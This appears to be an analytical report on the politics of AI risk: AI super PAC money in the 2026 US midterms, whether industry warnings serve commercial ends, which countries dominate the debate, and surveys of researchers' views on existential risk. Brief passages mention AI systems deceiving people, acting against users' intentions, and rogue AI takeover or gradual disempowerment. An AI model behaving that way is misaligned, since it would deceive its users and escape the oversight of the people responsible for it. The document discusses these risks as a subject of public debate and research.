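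The networks provided the fundraising totals reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Three weeks after Public First Action announced its $80 million total, Anthropic gave it another $20 million, which would bring the total to at least $100 million.

Four people gave more than half of the $140 million that Leading the Future says it raised. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave another $25 million. Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action, $40 million in all, would be roughly two-fifths of that group's total. Funding is therefore highly concentrated on both sides, although paying to spread a message doesn't guarantee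 that it gets attention.

The fundraising totals suggest that the industry's side had much more money, but it spent less on the elections. Gage reports that, by 6 November, super PACs favouring light regulation had spent $27.9 million on races for Congress, while those favouring stricter rules had spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, put the combined total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

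Some of the $44.4 million came from outside the AI safety community. Gage distinguishes that community from "AI populists" such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, whose backers include tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. The populists mainly object to who controls the technology. A tally that labels both groups "pro-safety" makes the existential-risk donors look more dominant than they were.

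Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. Subtracting that and the $27.9 million from the $140 million leaves more than $90 million. Some of it went to Build American AI and to state politics, including $3 million for a committee in Florida. The group may never have received some of the rest. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) found that Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Announced funding is therefore a poor guide to how much advertising voters saw.

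Political money can affect what people say even before it is spent. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that politicians might keep quiet about AI if they feared that a rich and ruthless group would attack them. Cryptocurrency companies set the example in 2024, when their super PAC spent tens of millions of dollars punishing opponents and rewarding allies. A count of quotations or advertisements would miss almost all of this influence, because it wouldn't include statements that politicians decided not to make.

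Leading the Future's money helped its opponents raise money. Eliosoff began donating because of the network's early fundraising, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to Public First's super PAC, also named the network as a motive. Public First's organisers attributed a surge in donations to a backlash against their opponents. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit for fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the flood of money to opposing camps had polarised the field when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

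The two networks give public-spirited reasons for their spending. Leading the Future's leaders argue that a single national framework would create jobs and help the United States compete with China. In its first donation announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited the dangers of misuse and of AI systems acting against their users' intentions. Both networks may be sincere, but they also have a commercial stake in the result.

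### Payments that voters can and can't trace

Neither side is consistently open about its money. Super PACs must name their donors, but 501(c)(4) nonprofits, named after a section of the tax code, don't have to, even when they pass donations on to a super PAC. Critics call this undisclosed funding "dark money".

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent, had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors. By the end of June, the nonprofit had given them over $11 million. It also paid for election work through Latino Victory Fund, another political group, which spent $2 million on advertising in a Colorado primary. Neither group disclosed the arrangement before the vote, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election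 spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

Transformer credited Leading the Future with naming all its donors. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the group had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules. Build American AI does not name its donors. Madson and another influencer, Megan Linke, labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the client.

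People inside the Leading the Future network disagree about whether OpenAI funds it. Nathan Leamer, director of Build American AI, wrote in a text message that OpenAI was one of the project's four funders. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, a spokesperson for Leading the Future denies that the network has ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have meant Brockman, who OpenAI says gave in a personal capacity.

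Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its first $20 million to influence federal elections, but many outlets reported that the money would pay for election advertising. Neither organisation corrected the reports until Transformer asked about the legality of the gift for its article *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Transformer thought the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First, because it made the group look like a serious rival to Leading the Future without having to spend the money.

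The restriction matters less than it seems. Under the usual interpretation of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) must spend less than half its money on election work, so each dollar of Anthropic's spent on public education lets the group spend almost a dollar of someone else's on elections. Public education can also closely resemble campaigning. One Public First Action advertisement told voters that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer, and urged them to call and ask him to stand strong for AI safeguards.

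Other donations are easier to trace. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee, which can give directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that employees would fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each per year.

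### Money and journalism

Much of what is public about these payments comes from Transformer, which describes itself as an editorially independent project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and publishes its standards and ethics policies. Transformer exposed the anonymous donations and the Colorado arrangement on the safety side, which is some evidence of its independence. But Tarbell could still influence which subjects Transformer covers without interfering in any particular article, and a few tough investigations can't rule that out.

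AI companies also have financial ties to the press. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on safety-funded creators included a notice that *The Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI. Readers can take the partnership into account, but they can't tell from the notice whether it affected the coverage.

### What the campaign money achieved

Election results are an unreliable measure of what the spending achieved because both networks often backed people who were likely to win anyway. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won. Gage found that the network entered three competitive races in the general election and lost them all. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) similarly concluded that pro-AI groups struggled to turn money into victories. Leading the Future may have expected this difficulty. A few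 days before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Spending by the other side has no clear record of success either. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one in Bores's primary, but Bores still lost to another Democrat who had campaigned on AI safety. The advertising in that race did at least mention AI. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes an early advertisement against Bores that warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Bores later said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue, which would mean his opponents had paid to draw attention to his own issue.

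In November, the Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. All ten candidates the populist groups targeted also lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Party affiliation explains these results better than AI money does. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had every reason to claim a victory for their cause, but they conceded in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear.

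### Do company leaders warn of danger for profit?

Critics accuse company leaders of talking about catastrophe to sell their products, distract from present harms or win rules that block rivals. Their best example is Anthropic. When it announced its second donation in July, Anthropic (2026) argued for regulation by citing its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The announcement could serve as both a warning to senators and an advertisement to heads of corporate security.

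Anthropic's policy proposals also fit the charge. It wants developers of the most powerful models to test them, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, which a company worth close to $1 trillion can afford more easily than a new competitor can. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. It presents both measures as ways to keep the United States and its allies ahead of authoritarian governments, but they would also hold back its foreign competitors. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic, so they stood to gain from a company known for taking seriously the kind of warnings they had paid for.

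A company can serve its own interests without lying, because it has many true or sincerely held claims to choose from and may repeat the ones that help it. This accusation is stronger than one of a secret plot, and harder to refute.

Alexander calls the plot version clearly false. He points to worried experts outside the companies and argues that several insiders gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably forgoing millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

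These cases are good evidence that the fear exists independently of the profits. They aren't evidence of how common it is, because employees who resign in alarm make news and those who resign for other reasons usually don't. They also provide little evidence about the motives of those who stayed. Even if Hinton, Bengio and Kokotajlo are sincere, a chief executive who says the same thing may be sincere too, or may be using a respectable warning for commercial gain.

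Alexander's second argument is that the leaders were worried before they had companies. Besides Amodei's 2013 debate with Yudkowsky, he cites a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said he hoped to get competing AI developers to cooperate on safety. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that might eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. In a *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?"

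This shows that Amodei did not invent the worry to promote Anthropic, but not that the worry has stayed independent of Anthropic's interests since. Anyone who believed in 2013 that AI would become immensely powerful had reason both to fear it and to found a company to build it. We would therefore expect a future AI executive to have been concerned early on, whether or not business interests later shaped that concern. The needs of a business can also determine which remedies someone proposes for a sincere, long-held worry, when they raise it and what they emphasize.

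Alexander's remaining argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Election spending supports him. If the industry as a whole wanted fear to lead to regulation, its investors would hardly have spent millions fighting the candidates who proposed it. At OpenAI, Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Brockman became one of the largest donors to the network that opposes strict rules. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Curi found that the industry's warnings had made its money harder for politicians to accept.

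The AI industry is divided, which rules out a single industry-wide plot but not a strategy by one company. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) misses this distinction. It treats more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, as one industry's attempt to buy the policies it prefers, although much of that money went to networks that fought each other. If strict rules would help Anthropic and hurt OpenAI, each company could still be following its own interest.

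The claim that warnings are a distraction is the weakest of the three. Economic harm got far more news coverage than existential risk from 2022 to 2024, so the warnings did not work very well as a distraction. The claim that they keep out rivals is stronger, and the best test of it is whether a company supports rules that would restrict it more than its competitors. Anthropic says governments should be able to slow or block the release of any model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Its own models would be among the first affected, which counts in its favour, though a company risks little by endorsing such a power until a legislature is close to granting it.

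## Which countries do the prominent voices come from?

Most of the company heads, donors and campaigners described so far work in the United States, with smaller numbers in Britain and Canada. No known study lists the most quoted people on AI risk by country, so we have to estimate the imbalance from counts of research papers, report writers, companies and official bodies. These counts give very different results. The United States' share of the writers of one international report is nearly eight times its share of the world's population, while its share of the members of a United Nations panel on similar topics is about a third of its share of AI research.

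### Research papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a machine-learning model to identify AI safety articles in a huge collection of academic work. ETO's *AI safety* gives totals for English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, and ETO publishes matching totals for AI research as a whole. An article counts for a country if at least one of its authors works there. Combining these totals with population shares from DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives two representation ratios for each country, one for AI safety and one for AI research as a whole.

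| Country | Share of AI safety articles | Share of all AI articles | Share of world population | Ratio to AI research | Ratio to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 14% | 4.2% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| China | 12% | 25% | 17.2% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| India | 4% | 10% | 17.8% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two American ratios, about 5 and 1.5, differ because the United States produces 3.3 times as much AI research as expected from its population (3.3 × 1.5 ≈ 5). Most of the American excess therefore comes from the country's strength in AI generally, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from a special interest in safety.

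China falls short for a different reason. Its researchers publish more AI articles than expected for its population, but only about 1.5% of those articles are about safety, compared with 4.5% of American ones. The gap is narrowing. Between 2019 and 2024, the yearly number of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, which started from very few.

These figures are rough. ETO defines AI safety very broadly, so many of the articles presumably have nothing to do with extinction. An earlier ETO analysis, *Still a drop in the bucket*, credited American organisations with 30% of about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500. The newer US total is lower, at 11,829, even though it covers a later period in a growing field. ETO must have changed its data or its classification, so the fall from 30% to 21% isn't evidence of American decline.

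Britain is more prominent among influential documents than among papers overall. *The AI risk repository* (2024), the collection of risk classifications that Allaham and colleagues used to sort the news, records where each document's corresponding author works. The United States has 22 documents, Britain 14, China 11 and Germany 8. ETO counts nearly five American safety articles for every British one, but in the repository the ratio is about three to two. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the most common affiliation, with six documents.

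Using AI researchers as the baseline also hides how little AI research comes from some regions. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 0.83% of AI publications in 2024, and Latin America and the Caribbean for 1.21%. More than a third of the publications have no known country, and leaving those out raises the two shares to only 1.3% and 1.9%. If voices in the debate matched these higher shares, about one in 75 would come from sub-Saharan Africa, where about 15% of the world's people live.

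### Two expert panels

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition. The United Nations later set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the 40 members by country. The table counts the report's 33 writers, excluding Bengio, the chair, by where their institutions are based.

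| Country or region | Writers of the *International AI Safety Report* | Members of the UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 2 |
| Britain | 11 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 1 |
| Africa | 0 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 4 |

Americans make up a third of the report's writers, which is 2.4 times the US share of AI research and 7.9 times its share of the world's population. They hold 5% of the seats on the UN panel, which is 1.2 times the US share of population but 0.4 times its share of AI research.

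The UN panel doesn't match population well either. India, with about 1.5 billion people, has one member, and so does Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000. The UN was balancing countries and regions, which is a different standard from population or expertise.

More countries had some part in the *International AI Safety Report* than are represented among its writers. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, though the United States isn't on the published list. The senior advisers include two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one in Brazil and one in Chile. But the national nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The writers' institutions are mostly in two countries, and the British government's AI Security Institute supplied much of the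 secretariat.

Who writes may affect which risks get attention. The 2026 report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and omits bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the UN panel's preliminary report includes bias, sexual deepfakes, the environmental impact of AI infrastructure and the difficulty of evaluating AI agents. Bengio chaired both the 2025 and 2026 editions, and he and his colleagues say they narrowed the new one partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work, so the omissions don't necessarily reflect which risks interest writers in rich countries.

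### Countries outside the room

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent international initiatives on AI and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. Those 118 countries make up 61% of the UN's 193 members, and most are in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania).

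The choice of initiatives partly determined the result. The advisory body left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which had far wider participation, because it was looking at efforts outside the UN. One of the seven it chose was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, so only G7 members could take part in all seven. The figure of 118 countries that took part in none is more informative, because taking part in any one initiative would have kept a country out of that count.

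Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* counters that "it makes sense that G7 members have taken the lead" because AI has advanced furthest there. That is a reasonable defence of American involvement, but it doesn't explain why Italy took part in all seven initiatives and China did not. It also makes technical capacity the standard for who leads on decisions that affect people everywhere.

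Attendance has since widened. In February 2026, India became the first country in the Global South to host an AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley. More than 100 countries sent representatives, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, and the leaders of Brazil, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka attended. But one participant reported that "Chinese participation was almost nonexistent", because the meeting overlapped with Chinese New Year.

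China and the United States both endorsed the final declaration of the India AI Impact Summit. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91. Many participants had hoped the summit would help middle-sized powers shape the technology, but Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that some left with mixed feelings because the declaration is not binding. For the same reason, a country's signature is weak evidence of its influence.

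### Signatures, laboratories and money

Organisers of public statements on AI risk often publicise how many Nobel laureates have signed, but rarely how many signatories come from each country. The website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in 2025, advertises more than 300 prominent figures, over 90 organisations, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award, but gives no totals by country. CoinGeek reported that the early supporters included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Taiwan AI Labs, so the list was not exclusively Western.

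An October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute checked who had signed at eight leading AI companies (*Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement*, 2025). Fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The only chief executive among the eight to sign was Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese company Z.ai. The institute found no signatories at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, so Zhang may not be typical of Chinese executives.

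AI companies and investment are more concentrated than research. American organisations contributed to 50 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, and Chinese organisations contributed to 30. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI that year and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. The Next Web (2026) reported that California alone received $218 billion. By this measure, the complaint that the debate centres on California is fairly accurate for the industry.

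There seems to be no complete count of AI safety nonprofits by country. The writers' affiliations in the *International AI Safety Report* suggest a cluster in Britain, as they include the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research, Forethought and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) also says Britain's influence is growing through its AI safety organisations.

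### Why these countries

The location of funding and AI laboratories explains much of the pattern. Journalists rely heavily on company sources, and many of the leading companies are American. A nonprofit that wants to advise those companies has good reason to open an office near them. Donors who made their fortunes in American technology know people there. Dependence on foreign technology may also limit who can speak with authority. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, a commentary from the Mexican university UDLAP, argues that countries relying on American or Chinese models have less ability to "participate meaningfully in decisions about AI governance".

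Britain's prominence owes more to government policy than to its AI industry. Stanford HAI credits Britain with only one notable model in 2025, but the British government convened the first AI Safety Summit, founded an institute to test advanced AI and helped to run the International AI Safety Report. Another medium-sized country could presumably gain similar prominence this way without building a rival to OpenAI.

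Most of these organisations work in English, which favours people who are fluent in it. But English can't be the whole explanation, because India has many English-speaking researchers and its share of safety articles is still well below its share of AI research.

Migration complicates any count based on where people work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at one. A count by employer treats them as Americans, although some may have learned about AI in Beijing and still read the Chinese press. A count by birthplace would also have problems, because it would treat Elon Musk, who grew up in South Africa, as an African voice.

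Travel costs and visas must keep some people away from conferences in San Francisco and London, but no known study counts how many. The reach of American media is also hard to measure, though there are signs of it. American companies run the platforms where much of the debate takes place, and Horváthová found that British newspapers relied heavily on Altman and Musk when they wrote about extinction. Nobody has traced how often newspapers in New York pick up warnings from newspapers in Nairobi or São Paulo.

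### What governments outside the West ask for

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the membership of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States had demanded the vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

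Uruguay's representative, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, called for "the fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance. Iran's representative said the "voice of developing countries must be heard". Both statements concern who makes the decisions more than which dangers matter most.

Governments have different priorities on AI's dangers. China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and equipment) as a "core issue". Mexico's representative praised the panel's mix of disciplines and regions. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* that safety for the Global South is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". In the same foreword, he asked for fair access to computing power and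 data, but also endorsed testing for dangerous capabilities, a favourite policy of the AI safety community.

The countries of the Global South do not form a bloc. Paraguay voted with Washington and Tunisia abstained. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* describes how governments in Delhi, Brasília and Jakarta now compete for influence over the rules. People in these countries also do not necessarily share their governments' concerns. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026), a review of attitudes by region, reports worries about government surveillance in the Middle East and South Africa, and about privacy in Brazil. Governments are unlikely to raise concerns about their own surveillance at the UN.

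African officials are the hardest to hear from directly. The UN's press release on the vote quotes or paraphrases delegates from ten countries, none of them African, although Africans hold a fifth of the panel's seats and most African states belong to the Group of 77. According to the review, South Africans are concerned with keeping control of local data so that AI's benefits stay in the local economy.

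### Is existential risk a Western worry?

The same review lists existential risk among the concerns of Western nations only. It describes China as focused on technological leadership, with some reservations about surveillance. Many critics of the AI safety community similarly assume that extinction is a preoccupation of rich Westerners whose more immediate needs are met.

Chinese sources contradict this. In 2026 President Xi Jinping said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition among countries". These quotations appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt the development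 of superintelligence, so it had strong reason to choose encouraging quotations and leave out speeches about winning the AI race.

The speeches may also serve China's interests. Xi called for "a consensus-based global governance framework", which would give Beijing more say over a technology in which American companies lead. Like company leaders' warnings, the speeches could be both self-interested and sincere.

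In July 2025 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, met Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive people. According to the International Dialogues on AI Safety's *IDAIS-Shanghai* (2025), they called for urgent cooperation to keep advanced systems under human control. The meeting belonged to a series that began in Oxford in 2023, so contact with the Western AI safety community may have helped spread the concern. If so, it is less independent of Western voices, but it could still be sincere.

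Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University what worried them about AI. Surveillance ranked first, followed by misinformation and then existential risk, which ranked above inequality and bias. This counts against the views that existential risk is a Western worry and that Chinese people care little about privacy. But the ranking does not show that the students were greatly alarmed, and 80% of them agreed that AI would do more good than harm. About 61% believed that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Students at China's two most prestigious universities are not typical of the country, however.

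Newer polls cover many more people but ask vaguer questions. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports the share of Gen Z (people born since the late 1990s) who consider the dangers of AI "very serious". The highest figures were 40% in the United States and India, and 39% in Indonesia and South Africa. The share was 24% in Germany, 18% in France and Sweden, 13% in Italy and China, and 12% in Japan and Thailand. These figures do not divide clearly between Western and other countries, since Italy matched China and the United States matched India.

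Public First, a research firm with no connection to the campaign group Public First Action, surveyed 18,000 people for a June 2026 poll in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. More than a third ranked AI among their top global concerns. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists job losses and loss of human control over advanced systems among the fears. In India, where hopes for AI have been high, the share of people nervous about it rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country covered by Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026).

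None of these polls gives comparable figures for fear of extinction, so they can't show that Indians worry about it as much as Americans do. But they do refute the broader idea that only people in rich countries are alarmed about AI.

China remains the main exception, with over 85% of people seeing more benefit than harm in AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* suggests that fear may be behind some of this enthusiasm. Many Chinese families remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and people who fear being left behind may rush to adopt a technology. In such a population, "optimism and fear can look identical from the outside". This is an interpretation rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason not to assume that people who answer a poll favourably are unworried.

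People also distrust the two countries that dominate AI. For *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China, as Stanford HAI notes.

### What English-language counts leave out

Almost every count, including most of those above, relies on English. ETO acknowledges in *The state of global AI research* that China's totals would probably be higher if the count included articles published only in Chinese. Including them wouldn't necessarily change China's representation ratio, because it would raise China's share of both safety articles and AI articles.

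As a rough estimate, suppose that including Chinese-language articles would double China's AI output. If safety were as rare in them as in the English ones, China's ratio to AI research would rise only from 0.48 to 0.54. If safety were twice as common, which is possible because scholars may prefer to write about law and ethics in their own language, the ratio would be about 0.73. For it to reach 1, nearly 6% of the Chinese-language articles would have to concern safety, which is higher than the American rate. Language bias could therefore explain part of China's shortfall, but probably not all of it.

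The baseline is uncertain too. ETO gives China 25% of AI articles, Stanford HAI gives it 17.8% for 2024 with many articles unassigned, and *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts its share at nearly 36% by 2025. Counts of researchers are also hard to compare. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) announced an analysis that found 30,000 active AI researchers in China, a pool that Information Today said "dwarfs its rivals". Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, but it uses a much looser definition and a dataset that excludes China. Comparing the two counts would wrongly suggest that the United States has seven times as many researchers as China, whereas the Digital Science analysis found that China has more.

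The main studies of speakers, news coverage and researchers' opinions all relied on English, so they can miss people who are prominent in other languages. A Brazilian professor who warned about AI every week in a Portuguese-language newspaper could be famous in Brazil and appear in none of them. International polls are less affected because pollsters can question people in their own languages, but polls measure what audiences think and don't show who gets to address them.

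## Do the prominent voices say what AI researchers think?

Even if the people who lead the debate come from a handful of countries, they could still accurately describe what the wider field believes. The two best-known attempts to find out what AI researchers think seem to disagree. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks for probabilities instead. In its 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and in its 2024 survey, over half put it at 10% or more.

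People on each side of the argument now have a survey to cite. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarizes the survey that produced the 3% figure, and its headline continues "Our survey suggests not". Alexander cites the 2024 result against the theory that the warnings are a corporate plot. The two results are compatible, but neither supports all the claims people have based on it.

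### One researcher, two answers

A researcher could be almost certain that criminals will use AI to cheat people, because they already do, and also put the chance that AI will one day wipe out humanity at 10%. If O'Donovan and colleagues asked for her greatest worry, she would write "misuse". If AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction, she would write "10%". If 97 out of 100 researchers were like her, the other three worried most about extinction, and all of them answered both surveys honestly, 3% would put existential risk first in the first survey and the median estimate in the second would be 10%.

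Her answers may not be consistent. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, far more than fraud will ever cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sees a similar apparent contradiction in the AI Impacts results. In *AI Impacts Survey*, he says that anyone who believed in a 10% chance of extinction should feel "extreme" concern about it, as he does.

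Her answers may be consistent, because worry doesn't follow that arithmetic. People tend to worry about things that are close, that they have seen happen, or that they might be able to prevent. A less flattering explanation is that her 10% isn't a settled belief. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI laboratory such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Each explanation is probably true of some researchers, but we can't tell from either survey which one applies.

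The two surveys agree on more than their headline results suggest. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about eleven things that might go wrong over the next 30 years. At least a third of respondents thought each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and more than half said so about false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Misinformation was also among the most common answers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Respondents to both surveys were mostly hopeful. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In AI Impacts' survey, 68% thought that AI able to outperform humans at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, though nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

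### What the 3% includes

Roughly 126 of the 3,718 people who answered the question, or 3.4%, named existential risk, which ranked 16th among the 51 categories. Each person could name only one worry, so every category got a small share. Bias got 4.5% and privacy got 4.0%, while energy use and environmental harm together got at most 2.7%. A small share therefore doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about a risk, whether that risk is extinction or bias.

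Several other categories are close to existential risk, so the result also depends on where the researchers drew the lines.

| Category | Share of replies | Gist of an example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People rely on AI for weighty decisions without knowing that it shares our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI takes over and humans die out |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Human-level AI is the most interesting worry |
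| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% | Human-level AI is coming and we are not ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans gradually lose power as AI becomes more capable |

These shares add up to 12.0%, which is an upper limit because O'Donovan and colleagues could give one reply up to three codes. Someone who wrote about misaligned AI killing everybody might therefore appear in the table twice. If the categories overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 4.0%.

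The share of researchers who worry most about losing control of AI probably lies between the two ends of that range. The reply about weighty decisions could easily refer to software that a bank uses today. On the other hand, a researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic would probably be counted under malicious use. At least some of the replies about disempowerment also belong with existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of human control. The 3.4% is therefore probably too low, but even if the true figure were 12%, most researchers would have a different main worry.

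That finding is evidence against the claim that AI researchers regard extinction as the main problem with AI. It is much weaker evidence for O'Donovan and colleagues' other conclusion, that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology". In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats humans at most tasks, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%).

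### Who answered

The surveys also reached different people, as the table shows.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June to July 2024 |
| People invited | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | Authors of papers in four computer-science categories |
| Invitations | 18,459 delivered | 99,516 sent |
| Answers used | 2,778 | 4,260 |
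| Answers used as a share of invitations | 15% | 4.3% |
| Payment | About $50 each | None |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis used the 4,260 who had also ticked a consent box. The 15% for AI Impacts isn't quite comparable because, according to AI Impacts, it counts anyone who answered at least one question and leaves out the 1,607 emails that bounced. About 95% of those respondents reached the end. Counting only people who finished, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for O'Donovan and colleagues. The money presumably helped AI Impacts get the higher rate.

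A low response rate skews a survey's results only when the people who answer differ from those who don't, a problem called non-response bias. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader worried that researchers who don't care about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and that they would have given lower estimates of the risk if they had.

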